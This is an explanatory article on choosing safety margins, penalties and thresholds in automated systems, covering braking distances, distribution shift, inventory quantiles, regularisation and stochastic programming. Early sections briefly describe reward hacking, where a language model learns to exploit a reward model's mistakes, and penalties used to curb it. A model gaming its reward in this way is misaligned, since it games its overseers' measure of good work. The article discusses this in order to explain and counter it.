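# Tuned safety margins versus modelled uncertainty in AI deployment

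## What are tuned safety settings, and what is the alternative?

A tuned safety setting is a number that developers choose to make an automated system more cautious, based on what worked well on past or simulated data. For example, automatic emergency braking software predicts how far a car will travel before it stops and compares that distance with the gap to the obstacle ahead. The prediction is never exact, since the road may be slicker or the car heavier than expected, so the developers add some metres to it. The car brakes when the gap shrinks to the total.

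The developers could tune the number of metres by trying several values and keeping one that gave few collisions and few needless stops. Alternatively, they could describe how wrong the prediction might be, decide how often they will tolerate a collision, and calculate the number of metres from those two things. The calculation needs an uncertainty model, which is an explicit description of what the developers do not know, usually a probability distribution or a set of possibilities. Both methods can produce the same number, but they differ in what happens once the roads or the cars change.

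### Margins, penalties and thresholds

The added metres are a safety margin, an amount added to or subtracted from an estimate so that errors do less harm. If ŷ is the estimate and m the margin, the system acts on ŷ + m. Engineers who multiply instead of adding call the multiplier a safety factor. Real self-driving software contains many such numbers. Autoware's *Road User Stop*, the manual page for one module of an open-source driving program, lists a default gap of 5.0 metres when the vehicle stops for a pedestrian or cyclist, and a minimum of 3.0 metres. None of the settings in its table depends on rain, fog or darkness. *VLM-CASE* (2026) instead describes a following distance whose margin grows with speed and poor visibility, and is zero when visibility is perfect.

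It is also easy to apply a safety margin in the wrong direction. *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (2022) considers a car in which a learned model estimates the road grip of the vehicle in front. If the estimate is too low, the software overestimates that vehicle's stopping distance and the car follows too closely. The safe correction here is to assume more grip, whereas for the car's own brakes it would be to assume less.

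A penalty coefficient is the weight on an unwanted quantity in an objective that also rewards a wanted one: maximise reward − β × (unwanted quantity). Language model training offers the standard AI example. Developers often train a model to produce answers that score well with a reward model, a second network that predicts which answers people prefer. The reward model makes mistakes, and a language model trained on its scores alone may learn to exploit them, which researchers call reward hacking. The usual remedy, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets it out, is to maximise

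reward − β × KL(new model ‖ reference model).

The KL term grows as the new model's output probabilities move away from those of a reference model, often the version from before this stage of training. Training depends only on the score when β is zero and hardly changes the model when β is very large. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that raising β keeps a model near its reference but reduces exploration. The penalty applies equally to all departures from the reference, including those where the reward model is reliable.

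A threshold is the score above or below which a system acts, abstains or raises an alarm. For example, a system might act only if its score s is greater than a threshold t. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes telling language models to answer only if they are more than t confident, with one point for a correct answer, none for "I don't know", and a loss of t/(1−t) points for an error. A model whose answer is right with probability p can then expect p − (1−p) × t/(1−t) points from answering, which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75, an error loses three points. A threshold can therefore be calculated from the penalty for an error, without tuning, provided that p is trustworthy. The paper acknowledges that matching penalties to real harms is impractical because harms differ between problems, applications and users.

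### Deriving caution from an uncertainty model

Karjol and Alawneh (2026) carried out the calculation for emergency braking in *Real-Time GPU-Accelerated Monte Carlo Evaluation of Safety-Critical AEB Systems Under Uncertainty*. They gave initial speed, tyre grip, slope, vehicle mass and air drag each a bell-shaped (normal) distribution. Speed, for instance, had a mean of 30 metres per second and a standard deviation of 2. They simulated 12,000 stops, drawing a new value for each of the five unknowns every time. The stopping distances averaged 79.2 metres, with a standard deviation of 12.2. A car that began to brake 79.2 metres from a stationary obstacle would hit it in about 47% of cases.

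The calculation also needs a tolerated failure rate. If that rate is 1%, the car needs a gap at least as long as 99% of the simulated stops. This gap, the 99% quantile, is 111.1 metres. The margin is the 31.9 metres between this gap and the average stop. Tolerating a 5% failure rate lowers the required gap to 100.6 metres, and tolerating only 0.1% raises it to 122.7 metres.

If prediction errors follow a normal distribution centred on zero, the margin equals the standard deviation of the error times the normal quantile for the required probability. *Energy-efficient Reactive and Predictive Connected Cruise Control* (2022) sets a vehicle's following distance this way. The required probability is a design choice, set at 99% for the next moment and relaxed to 50% ten seconds ahead, where the margin falls to zero.

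The shape of the distribution also matters. Putting Karjol and Alawneh's mean and standard deviation into the normal formula gives about 117 metres for a 0.1% failure rate, almost 6 metres short of what their simulation requires, because the simulated distances have a longer tail on the dangerous side. Power grid operators also have to choose an acceptable failure rate and a distribution. *Security Constrained Optimal Power Flow with Distributionally Robust Chance Constraints* (2015) derives margins for forecast errors and notes that larger margins reduce violations of the grid's limits but make power more expensive, so both choices need care. One can also take the quantile directly from recorded errors, which is roughly the idea of conformal prediction.

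The approach also applies to penalties. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) replaces the single reward for each answer with a distribution of plausible rewards, and trains the model on a value below the average. For a normal distribution, this value is the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, so answers with more uncertain scores get a larger penalty. β is still a free choice, and the paper sets it equal to the KL coefficient for simplicity.

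### What more data can and cannot cure

Some of the uncertainty in these distributions is *aleatory* (often "aleatoric" in machine learning papers), which means it comes from variation in the world itself. *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* (2026) explains that more data can sharpen an estimate of how large this variation is, but the variation remains. Some of the uncertainty is *epistemic*, which means it comes from lack of knowledge, and more information reduces it. In *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Valdenegro-Toro (2026) illustrates aleatory uncertainty with a person who measures a table repeatedly with a ruler and gets slightly different readings. He illustrates epistemic uncertainty with a classifier trained on 100 pictures of dogs and one of a cat, which would do badly on cats but improve with more pictures of them.

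The line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the model in use. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that a coin toss counts as aleatoric, yet someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the result better than chance. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) goes further and argues that the usual two-way split contains contradictions. The rough distinction is still useful for setting margins. Tuning on past data can allow for variation present in those data, because that variation affects the errors developers measure, but it cannot allow for conditions the data lack, such as ice if the car never drove on it.

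### When the data change

Distribution shift is a difference between the data on which developers tuned a system and the data it meets in use. The standard definitions, which *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) lays out, distinguish three kinds by what changes and what stays fixed:

- **Covariate shift:** different inputs occur, but the same input still leads to the same outcomes with the same probabilities. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) gives the example of a traffic-light controller that takes the number of vehicles in each lane as its input and meets traffic volumes unlike those in training.
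- **Label shift:** outcomes become more or less common, but each outcome still produces the same inputs. In a flu epidemic more patients have flu, with the usual symptoms. A patient with those symptoms is now more likely to have it, and the probability that a diagnostic model learned in summer is too low.
- **Conditional shift** (or concept shift): the same input leads to different outcomes. A car with worn brakes needs more distance to stop from the same speed on the same road.

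Shift undermines calibration, which is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a calibrated model gives answers with 80% confidence, about 80% of them are correct. Calibration depends on the population of cases as well as the model, so a model that is calibrated in testing can lose calibration in use without itself changing. Calibration also differs from accuracy. A weather forecaster who gives the long-run average chance of rain every day is calibrated, but the forecasts don't distinguish rainy days from dry ones.

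A silent failure is a loss of protection that produces no error, alarm or visible change in the system. Karjol and Alawneh assumed an average grip (friction coefficient) of 0.8. On a slippery road with a coefficient of 0.4, a basic physics calculation gives a stopping distance of about 115 metres from 30 metres per second, before allowing for brake delay. The 111.1-metre gap, which was meant to fail once in a hundred stops, would then be too short for an ordinary stop, while the software would run as before.

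Changes inside the system can have the same effect. Sculley, Holt and colleagues warned in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015) that people often set decision thresholds by hand, and that an old threshold may be invalid once the model updates on new data.

### How developers tune

Tuning starts with a measure of performance, such as total cost, or the number of collisions plus a weighted count of needless stops. The developers then try candidate values, score each one, and keep the best. In *The parametric cost function approximation*, Powell treats this as an optimisation problem, where the aim is to find the setting θ that gives the best expected total result when the system makes all its decisions using θ. The trial runs can use a simulator with random events, a replay of historical data (backtesting), or the real world. Real-world trials avoid the approximations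 of a simulator but are slow, since testing one day of operation takes a day. Powell writes that they are also the most common kind in practice, often with no formal process for learning from them.

Some tuning is systematic. *Chance Constraint Tuning for Optimal Power Flow* (2020) tunes a safety parameter to meet an explicit target rate of violations on a power grid. A larger parameter always means fewer violations, so the method can repeatedly halve the range of candidate values until the rate meets the target. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) tunes a coefficient in its reward model by checking for signs of reward hacking. These signs appeared late in training when the coefficient was below 0.1, but not at 0.1 or above, so the paper uses 0.1.

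Other tuning depends on local judgement. Autoware's *Tuning planning* describes adapting the driving software to one university campus and one small vehicle that cruises at 15 km/h. The guide keeps the vehicle out of the opposite lane. This leaves too little room to pass some obstacles, so the guide reduces the sideways avoidance margin from 1.0 metre to 0.5.

That half metre depends on the narrow vehicle, the low speed and the campus lanes. The settings file gives only a name, a number and a unit, so a team that copied the line into a delivery van's software would get no warning that the number was chosen for a different vehicle. Sculley and colleagues describe it as a bad habit in machine learning engineering to store a threshold as a bare number, with no record of what it is for or which model it belongs to.

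Even an instruction in plain English can fail to transfer from one model to another. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers told language models to abstain when their confidence fell below a stated percentage. The wording they had used with OpenAI's GPT-4o barely worked on Google's Gemma 3 27B, which abstained less than 5% of the time until the stated threshold reached 80%. The researchers generated 20 paraphrases to look for one that worked.

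### The case for tuning and the case against

Powell and Ghadimi (2022) defend how practitioners plan in *The Parametric Cost Function Approximation*. Grid operators, airlines and retailers have long planned with a single forecast and then protected the plan with reserve generators, slack in the timetable or buffer stock. Researchers have criticised such plans for ignoring uncertainty. Powell and Ghadimi reply that these adjustments are how planners deal with uncertainty, and that the adjusted plan is about as easy to compute as an unprotected one. Methods that represent many possible futures are much harder to compute, and are only workable with simplifications of their own. The simulator used to tune the adjustments can be far more realistic, because no pending decision has to wait for it. They admit that the approach requires a good sense of how uncertainty should change the plan, and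 that tuning remains difficult.

Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, define safety as reducing both the expected harm and the epistemic uncertainty about harm. Choosing whatever performs best on average over past data addresses only the expected harm. Their example is the confidence threshold. Many classifiers treat a case as uncertain when it lies near the boundary between two categories, which is reasonable where training examples are plentiful. Where there are none, the boundary's position depends almost entirely on the type of model, so a case can lie far from the boundary and pass the threshold even though its classification is a guess. They recommend sending unusual cases to a person whatever the confidence score. An earlier paper, *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016), limits this criticism to consequential decisions such as medical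 diagnosis, loans and prison sentences. Varshney thinks good average performance is enough when a website chooses its top news story, because errors do little harm and data is abundant.

Powell and Ghadimi still use an uncertainty model. It generates the random events in the simulator used for tuning, but the working system receives only the resulting number. The critics' objection applies to this step, because the assumptions are not passed on with the number and someone has to remember to revisit them. A system that calculates its margin from an uncertainty model at least has its assumptions written down, so an engineer can compare them with road conditions, but the engineer still has to do so. Karjol and Alawneh state their assumed grip of 0.8, yet on a road with half that grip their margin is as wrong as a tuned one.

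## When does one tuned number do the work of an uncertainty model?

Whether an uncertainty model protects better than a tuned number depends on what changes, and an invented example makes this easy to calculate.

Suppose a car predicts its stopping distance before it brakes. The predictions are right on average, and their errors are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 5 metres in clear weather and 15 metres in fog. Half of all stops happen in fog. A stop is a miss if it is longer than the prediction plus the safety margin, and the developers tolerate misses in 5% of stops.

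### One margin for all weather, or one for each

If the developers tune a single margin on a long record of stops, they arrive at 19.2 metres. In fog this is 1.28 standard deviations, and about 10% of errors are larger. In clear weather it is 3.84 standard deviations, and fewer than one error in 10,000 is larger. The overall miss rate is 5%, which meets the developers' target, but nearly all the misses happen in fog.

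Alternatively, they can set the margin at 1.645 standard deviations, which is 8.2 metres in clear weather and 24.7 metres in fog. The miss rate is then 5% in both. The average margin is 16.4 metres, almost 3 metres less than the fixed one, because the car doesn't need most of the fixed margin on clear days.

Suppose fog becomes more common and covers 90% of stops. This is covariate shift, because each kind of weather still produces the same errors as before. The fixed margin now misses 9% of stops, while the scaled margin still misses 5%. The scaled margin's average rises to 23.0 metres, but it doesn't need retuning as long as the car can recognise fog.

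Suppose instead that fog still occurs at half of all stops but becomes denser. The true standard deviation in fog doubles to 30 metres, while the software still uses 15. This is conditional shift, and both margins fail about equally.

| Conditions | Misses with the fixed margin (19.2 m) | Misses with the scaled margin | Average scaled margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| As tuned, half of stops in fog | 5.0% | 5.0% | 16.4 m |
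| 90% of stops in fog | 9.0% | 5.0% | 23.0 m |
| Half of stops in fog, fog error doubled | 13.0% | 12.8% | 16.4 m |

The scaled margin misses 21% of stops in the dense fog, slightly fewer than the fixed margin's 26%, but it still misses its usual 5% in clear weather. Modelling the scale of the errors therefore protects against a changed mix of known conditions, but not against a change that the model leaves out.

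The mix of inputs can also change in a way that makes a tuned margin wider than it needs to be. In a small simulation in *Bayes with No Shame* (2026), outcomes vary more when the input is high. When inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an interval that reaches 2.51 units to either side contains the true value in 90.0% of cases. When low inputs become more common, the same interval contains it in 94.6% of cases, and 2.13 units to either side would have been enough for 90%. This excess caution causes no failures, so it can easily persist.

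Developers who know how the mix has changed can correct a fixed margin without modelling the errors. *KMM-CP* (2026) describes weighting each past case by how much more or less common its conditions have become, and then taking the quantile of the weighted record. With fog at 90%, each foggy stop would count 1.8 times and each clear one 0.2 times. The single margin would rise to 23.9 metres and the miss rate would return to 5%. This only works if the record contains every condition that now occurs, because foggy stops can't be given more weight if none were recorded.

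Conditional shift is harder to repair because old records describe a relationship that no longer holds. Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, measured the effect on an image classifier that returns a list of possible labels for each photograph. They set its threshold on clean photographs so that the list would contain the right label 90% of the time, then added noise to the test images. The list contained the right label 87% of the time with the mildest noise and 50% with the strongest.

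A system can catch up if it keeps estimating the scale from its own recent errors. *Empirical safety stock estimation based on kernel and GARCH models* (Trapero, Cardós and Kourentzes, 2018) describes a common method, in which the new variance estimate is α times the latest squared error plus (1 − α) times the old estimate. If the car did this for foggy stops with α = 0.1, the expected variance estimate after 20 of them would correspond to a standard deviation of 28.6 metres, close to the true 30. The car's margin would still be too small in the first dense fog, and somebody has to choose α.

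### The same problem in tunnels and warehouses

Robots that navigate tunnels and mines by laser have much the same problem as the car. Kim and Kim (2026), in *KEPT*, write that a single margin for a whole route is too small in thick fog and so large in clear air that it closes passages the robot could use. Their system compares the share of laser pulses that return from each direction with the share its map predicts, and sorts the result into four classes of severity. Each class has its own margin, large enough to cover about 90% of the recorded map errors in that class. On held-out recordings, coverage in each class stayed near the 90% target.

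Their guarantee assumes that errors on a new drive resemble the recorded errors of the same class. The classes handle a tunnel with more fog than usual, but they would not handle a new kind of smoke that lets the same share of pulses through and distorts the distances more. This is the same problem the car had in dense fog.

Modelling the scale also brings little if the scale hardly varies. In *Safety stock calculation with heteroscedastic, autocorrelated and non-normal forecast errors*, Fernández-Palacios, Ceballos and Muñoz-Ocaña (2026) studied safety stock, the extra units a company holds in case demand exceeds the forecast. Using a statistical test on 153 products from one consumer goods company, they found that the variance of the errors depended on the size of the forecast for 47.1% of the products. They then simulated 2025 with and without adjusting the stock for this dependence. The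 adjustment raised the share of units delivered by an average of 0.135 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The gain was larger for products with stronger evidence of changing variance, although that result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.044). For this company, a constant scale was a reasonable approximation across the product range as a whole.

### The newsvendor formula

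Inventory theory has an exact answer to how large a margin should be. A newsvendor buys papers in the morning without knowing how many customers will come. Each paper too few costs c_u in lost profit, and each paper too many costs c_o. It is worth ordering one more paper as long as the expected loss from not having it is greater than the expected loss from being left with it:

P(demand > order) × c_u > P(demand ≤ order) × c_o.

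The best order covers demand with probability c_u/(c_u + c_o), so it is that quantile of demand. A vendor with information x, such as the weekday or the weather, should order the same quantile of demand given x, a version of the rule given by van der Haar, Willems and colleagues (2026) in *Optimal Feature-Based Newsvendor Policies under Censored Demand*. If a missed sale costs $3 (c_u) and an unsold paper costs $1 (c_o), the vendor needs the 75% quantile. If demand is normal with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, this is 100 + 0.674 × 20, or about 113 papers.

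A tuned constant can reproduce the quantile of demand exactly if demand equals a forecast μ(x) plus an error whose distribution is the same for every x. The quantile of demand is then μ(x) + k, where k is the quantile of the error. A vendor who tries different values of k on enough past data will settle near 13 or 14 papers without needing to know about normal distributions. Trapero and colleagues set safety stock with the usual formula for a margin under normal errors, on the condition that the errors are also independent and have constant variance.

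If the errors grow in proportion to the forecast, the right tuned number is a multiplier. If their standard deviation is 20% of the forecast, the vendor should order 1.135 times the forecast every day. Adding a constant 13 papers would be too little when the forecast is 300, which needs 40 extra, and too much when the forecast is 50, which needs 7. One tuned number is enough in either case if the developers choose correctly between adding and multiplying.

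The car's 5% tolerance corresponds to treating a missing metre as 19 times as bad as a spare one, since 19/(19 + 1) is 95%. If each spare metre counts as a loss of 1, the expected loss per stop is 26.3 with the fixed margin and 20.6 with the scaled margin. The gap comes entirely from using one constant for errors of two different sizes. Its size is only illustrative, because real collisions don't do a fixed amount of harm per missing metre.

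### A penalty that is an uncertainty model in disguise

*Robust Regression and Lasso* (Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, 2008) proves that a common penalty on the size of a model's coefficients is exactly equivalent to protection against errors in the data. The link to uncertainty is less obvious for penalties than for margins, because an objective such as "error plus a weight times the size of the coefficients" does not explicitly include anything unknown.

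A haulier wants to know how many extra metres a lorry needs to stop for each tonne it carries. The two measurements are 5 extra metres with a load of 1 tonne and 8 with a load of 2 tonnes. The model is extra distance = w × load. Ordinary least squares finds the w that minimises the overall error, defined as the square root of the sum of the squared errors. This gives w = 4.2, with an overall error of 0.89 metres.

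Now suppose the weighing scale was unreliable, so the recorded loads may be wrong by up to 1 tonne overall, measured in the same way. With w = 4, the model fits the second lorry exactly and predicts 1 metre too little for the first. The error would increase most if the first lorry was actually empty. The model would then predict 0 metres for it instead of 4, and the error would grow from 1 metre to 5, which is the original error plus 1 × w.

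The same holds for any w. If the loads are wrong by at most c tonnes overall, the predictions change by at most c × |w| metres, and in the worst case this change adds fully to the error that is already there. Minimising the worst-case error therefore means minimising

overall error + c × |w|.

With c = 1, the best choice is w = 4.0. Its worst-case error is 5.0 metres, compared with 5.09 for the least-squares value of 4.2. With several inputs, each with its own bound, the penalty becomes the sum of c_i × |w_i|. If all the bounds are equal, this is the lasso, a standard regression method. The lasso usually squares the error term, but Xu and colleagues note that the two versions are equivalent after a change in the penalty coefficient.

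Statisticians often tune the lasso's coefficient by trial and error. The theorem shows what that number means. In the lorry example, c is an error in tonnes, so the haulier could compare it with the accuracy of the scale. If the scale is accurate to 0.1 tonnes, a tuned value of 1 tonne is either too large or protects against something other than weighing errors.

In general, adding a penalty and protecting against worst-case data errors give different results. Bertsimas and Copenhaver (2014), in *Characterization of the equivalence of robustification and regularization*, worked out exactly when the two are equivalent in linear regression. The way one measures the model's error must suitably match the set of data errors to guard against.

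A penalty that is exactly equivalent to an uncertainty model may still protect against the wrong errors. In the lorry example, the penalty lowers w from 4.2 to 4.0, so the predicted extra distance for a 10-tonne load falls from 42 metres to 40 and the lorry brakes later. The penalty limits errors in both directions, but only an underestimate of the braking distance is dangerous.

Zhang, Mao and Wang (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Quantile Regression*, studied a one-sided version. They predict a quantile, as the newsvendor does, and protect it against every distribution within a chosen distance of the data, measured by how far the data points must move to turn one distribution into the other. The solution contains a penalty on the coefficients and, for most versions of the distance, also adds a constant to the prediction. The constant is positive for quantiles above the median.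 With no inputs and movement measured as a root mean square, their formula for the 95% quantile gives a constant of about 2.06 times the chosen distance. This constant is a safety margin produced by the uncertainty model, and a developer who tuned only the penalty would leave it out.

Long and colleagues give an even simpler case. Adding r metres, with r chosen separately, to the 95% quantile of the recorded errors gives a margin that covers at least 95% of errors under every distribution reachable by moving each recorded error by at most r. Rounding the car's margin up from 19.2 to 22 metres therefore protects against any change that lengthens each stop by up to 2.8 metres. It doesn't protect against the dense fog, which turns an error of 20 metres into one of 40.

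### How much data tuning needs

A system can have a nonzero failure rate even if it has never failed in testing. After n independent trials without a failure, one can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. This is because, if the true rate is p, the probability of no failures is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is very close to 3. For 300 trials without a failure, the bound is 1%, and a single failure among them would raise it to about 1.6%.

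Long and colleagues list the exact number of recorded errors a team needs before it can use the largest one as its margin with 95% confidence: 59 for a miss rate of 5%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. A team with 100 recorded stops can't justify a margin for a 1% miss rate from the record alone.

The bound applies to the mixture of conditions in the trials. If only 30 of 300 clean stops took place in fog, the bound for fog is about 10%. A simulator can supply as many trials as the developers want, which is one attraction of the tuning that Powell and Ghadimi recommend, but the bound then applies only to performance in the simulator.

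With too little data, it is also a matter of luck whether a tuned threshold meets its target. Long and colleagues drew 1,000 photographs at random, set the image classifier's threshold for 90% coverage, and repeated this 1,000 times. Average coverage was 90.1%, but only 54.7% of the thresholds reached 90%, so a developer who tunes once has only slightly better than an even chance of meeting the target. A slightly stricter rule met it in 90.4% of the repetitions but increased the average list from 1.8 labels to 2.0.

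Tail data is also scarce for uncertainty models. Fernández-Palacios and colleagues fitted several types of distribution to four years of forecast errors. For several products, some of these (Weibull, Cauchy and lognormal) implied safety stocks far beyond what the observed errors could support, and the researchers rejected them. In such cases the size of the margin depends mainly on the type of distribution. The researchers also left out 2020 because of the pandemic. This is sensible for planning an ordinary year, but without that year's data, neither a tuned stock nor a modelled one will allow for a similar disruption.

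A safety setting can also hide the data that developers would need to improve it. If a shop stocks 100 newspapers and sells them all, demand may have been 100 or 150. van der Haar and colleagues point out that companies often observe only their sales, and that the upper quantiles of demand are most likely to be missing. They show how to estimate a given quantile from sales records if the shop has sometimes stocked enough to observe demand at that level.

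### Why the best of many settings looks too good

The 3/n bound assumes that the developers chose the setting before the trials. Usually they try many and keep the best. Suppose they test 20 settings in 100 trials each, and every setting has a true failure rate of 3%. Each setting has a 4.8% chance of having no failures. If the results are independent, there is a 62% chance that at least one setting has none. The developers would pick that setting and conclude with 95% confidence that it fails less than 3% of the time, but it is no better than the other 19. When all the settings run on the same recordings, their results are positively correlated, which reduces the bias but doesn't remove it.

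Even with a single margin, the recorded miss rate is biased slightly low. Suppose the developers have 100 recorded errors and choose the 95th smallest as the margin. Five errors are larger, so the recorded miss rate is 5%, but the expected rate on new stops is 6/101, or 5.9%. Conformal prediction corrects for this by choosing a slightly larger error as the margin. Kim and Kim use the error with rank (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up, where n is the number of recorded errors and α is the tolerated miss rate. Here that is the 96th smallest error, which has an expected miss rate of just under 5%.

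The general fix is to use a held-out set, data that play no part in the choice. The developers choose the winner on the first 100 trials and then run it on 100 new ones. It still fails in 3% of cases, so they should expect about three failures, and the chance of another run with no failures is back to 4.8%. The 3/n bound is valid for this second test.

Fernández-Palacios and colleagues fitted their method on data from 2021 to 2024 and kept 2025 for testing. The target was to deliver 98% of the units customers ordered. In the simulation of 2025, their method delivered 97.4% and the company's existing method delivered 96.7%, so fitting on four full years of data did not guarantee that their method would meet the target the following year.

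If developers retune after a poor held-out result, the held-out set becomes tuning data and they need a fresh set for testing. A held-out set from the same months as the tuning data has the same share of fog, so it corrects the selection bias but cannot be used to detect distribution shift.

Kim and Kim note that their coverage figure describes the map as a whole and does not automatically apply to the places the vehicle enters. The route planner selects those places after tuning, using the same map that contains the errors, so it may select a gap that appears only because the sensor mismeasured a wall.

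### The conditions for equivalence

A tuned number gives the same protection as a correct uncertainty model if four conditions hold:

1. The scale of the errors is stable. A constant margin needs errors of the same size everywhere, and a constant factor needs errors that grow in proportion to the prediction. Developers can check this by comparing miss rates between conditions, such as fog and clear weather, since the overall rate can be exactly on target when neither of the separate rates is.

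2. The cases in use come from the same distribution as the tuning cases. This includes how common each condition is, and also any selection that the system makes for itself, such as a planner's choice of route.

3. The data contain enough of the tail. To support a failure rate of p, the developers need at least 3/p trials without a failure. They need that many in each condition for which they want the guarantee, and the trials must come after they have chosen the setting.

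4. The setting acts in the right place. It has to push in the dangerous direction, which the lorry's penalty did not, and it has to cover the quantity on which the outcome depends. Safety stock, for instance, has to cover the total error over all the weeks before new production can arrive. A common rule multiplies the weekly standard deviation by the square root of the number of weeks, which is correct if the weekly errors are independent and equally variable. In half of the products that Fernández-Palacios and colleagues studied, one week's error tended to carry over to the next, with an average correlation of 0.35. If that correlation fades geometrically, the standard deviation over four weeks is 2.58 times the weekly one. The rule gives 2, which makes the stock more than a fifth too small however carefully the company has tuned the multiplier for a single week.

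## Can a tuned deterministic plan match stochastic programming?

A safety setting may protect a single quantity, such as a braking distance, or a plan with thousands of linked decisions, such as which power stations to run tomorrow. Many planners start from a deterministic plan, which treats one forecast as certain, and add tuned reserves or slack. Stochastic programming instead includes a model of the uncertainty in the planning calculation, which then determines how cautious the plan is.

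### Planning for several futures at once

The most common version has two stages. The planner makes some decisions now, learns what happened, and then responds. The calculation works like this:

1. Take a candidate for the decision that the planner must make now, x, and work out its cost.
2. Draw up a list of scenarios with a probability for each, usually by sampling from an uncertainty model.
3. For each scenario ω, find the cheapest response that is still possible after x. Call its cost Q(x, ω).
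4. Multiply each Q(x, ω) by the scenario's probability p(ω) and add up the results.

The best decision is the x that minimises

cost(x) + Σ p(ω) × Q(x, ω).

Higle and Wallace (2003), in *Sensitivity Analysis and Uncertainty in Linear Programming*, give an example small enough to check by hand. A furniture company makes desks, which cost $42.40 each and sell for $60, and tables, which cost $27.80 and sell for $40. Demand has a 30% chance of being low (50 desks and 20 tables), a 40% chance of being medium (150 desks and 110 tables) and a 30% chance of being high (250 of each). Suppose the company has to make the furniture before it knows the demand, and unsold pieces are worth nothing.

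Average demand is 150 desks and 125 tables. If the company makes exactly that many and assumes it will sell them all, it predicts a profit of $4,165. The true expected profit is $865, because low demand would bring a loss of $6,035.

The stochastic programme makes 50 desks and 110 tables, for an expected profit of $1,142. A 51st desk would sell only if demand was medium or high, so its expected revenue is 70% of $60, or $42, which is 40 cents less than it costs to make. By the same calculation, each table from the 21st to the 110th has an expected revenue of $28, which is 20 cents more than it costs to make.

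The value of the stochastic solution is the gain from using the stochastic plan instead of the plan for average values, when both are tested on all the scenarios. Here it is $277. Researchers often quote this measure in favour of stochastic programming, but it compares the stochastic plan with a plan that has no safety margin.

If the company keeps the deterministic plan but multiplies its demand forecasts by a tuned number θ, the best value of θ is 1/3, which gives 50 desks, about 42 tables and an expected profit of $1,128. This recovers 95% of the value of the stochastic solution. With separate multipliers, 1/3 for desks and 0.88 for tables, the company gets exactly the stochastic plan.

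Now suppose that the probability of low demand rises to 40%, the probability of medium demand falls to 30%, and nobody notices.

| Plan | Desks | Tables | Expected profit as planned | Expected profit after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average demand | 150 | 125 | $865 | −$95 |
| Average demand × 1/3 | 50 | 42 | $1,128 | $1,042 |
| Stochastic programme | 50 | 110 | $1,142 | $782 |
| Stochastic programme, rerun with the new probabilities | 50 | 20 | $1,124 | $1,124 |

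The stochastic plan now does worse than the tuned one. *Modeling with Stochastic Programming* (King and Wallace, 2012) describes deterministic plans as balancing on a knife edge, because they fit one set of inputs and can be very bad for similar ones. The stochastic plan is similarly sensitive to its probabilities, because 90 of its 110 tables depend on a margin of 20 cents each. The tuned plan did better only because its single multiplier happened to keep the number of tables low. If the company learns the new probabilities, it can rerun the stochastic programme and earn $1,124. Retuning the multiplier would gain nothing, because 1/3 is still its best value.

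### Moving the uncertainty into the simulator

Powell and Ghadimi's parametric cost function approximation is a general form of this tuned plan. The planner keeps a deterministic model and adds parameters where uncertainty is likely to cause problems. For example, a route planner can replace each road's average travel time with its θ-th percentile, which steers drivers away from roads with occasional long delays. A reservoir operator can tune upper and lower water limits to leave room for unexpected rain and keep water for a dry spell. The parameters can also go into the objective. A haulage company assigning drivers to loads can add a bonus of θ for every hour a load has waited, so that loads in remote places eventually get a driver.

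To state the tuning problem formally, let S_t be everything the planner knows at time t, including the current forecasts. Let X(S_t | θ) be the decision that the adjusted plan produces, C its cost, and W_{t+1} the news that arrives afterwards. The aim is to

minimise over θ: E[ C(S_0, X(S_0 | θ)) + … + C(S_T, X(S_T | θ)) ],

where S_{t+1} = M(S_t, X(S_t | θ), W_{t+1}).

The function M describes how the system moves from one state to the next. E is the average over all possible outcomes, which a simulator estimates from many runs.

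A stochastic programme includes the average over scenarios in the planning problem, so the planner must recalculate it for every new plan. The tuned deterministic method uses this average only during tuning. Powell and Ghadimi describe this as shifting the modelling of uncertainty from the planning model to the simulator. Their method also allows for events that standard scenario methods exclude, such as news that depends on the planner's own earlier decisions.

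### The energy storage experiment

Powell and Ghadimi tested their method on a system that *Stochastic Optimization with Parametric Cost Function Approximations* (2017) had used as an illustration. An operator must meet changing electricity demand using a wind farm, a battery, and a grid whose prices vary at random. New wind forecasts arrive every hour, and the predicted peak can move by hours during the day. The researchers started from real forecasts supplied by PJM Interconnection, an American grid operator, and simulated each revision as a normally distributed error.

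Every hour, the deterministic plan solves an optimisation problem for the hours ahead and carries out only the decisions for the current hour. The tuned version multiplies each forecast by a coefficient that depends on how far ahead it looks:

planned wind use τ hours ahead ≤ θ_τ × wind forecast for τ hours ahead.

A coefficient below 1 makes the operator count on less wind and keep more energy in storage, while one above 1 does the opposite. Ghadimi, Perkins and Powell (2019) adjust the demand forecasts in the same way in *Reinforcement Learning via Parametric Cost Function Approximation for Multistage Stochastic Programming*. They prove that all the coefficients should be 1 if the forecasts are perfect and cover the whole period. With imperfect forecasts, the best values lay between 0 and 2.

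Tuning this many coefficients is difficult because every simulation result is noisy and there is no convenient formula for how the cost changes with θ. *Stochastic Search for a Parametric Cost Function Approximation* (Ghadimi and Powell, 2022) therefore estimates the slope numerically. The method it builds on changes all the coefficients slightly at once, each up or down at random, and compares the simulated cost with the cost after the opposite change. These two evaluations are enough to estimate a direction for every coefficient, however many there are. The algorithm takes a small step in that direction and repeats. The simulations were so noisy that Ghadimi and Powell had to average about 20 at a time.

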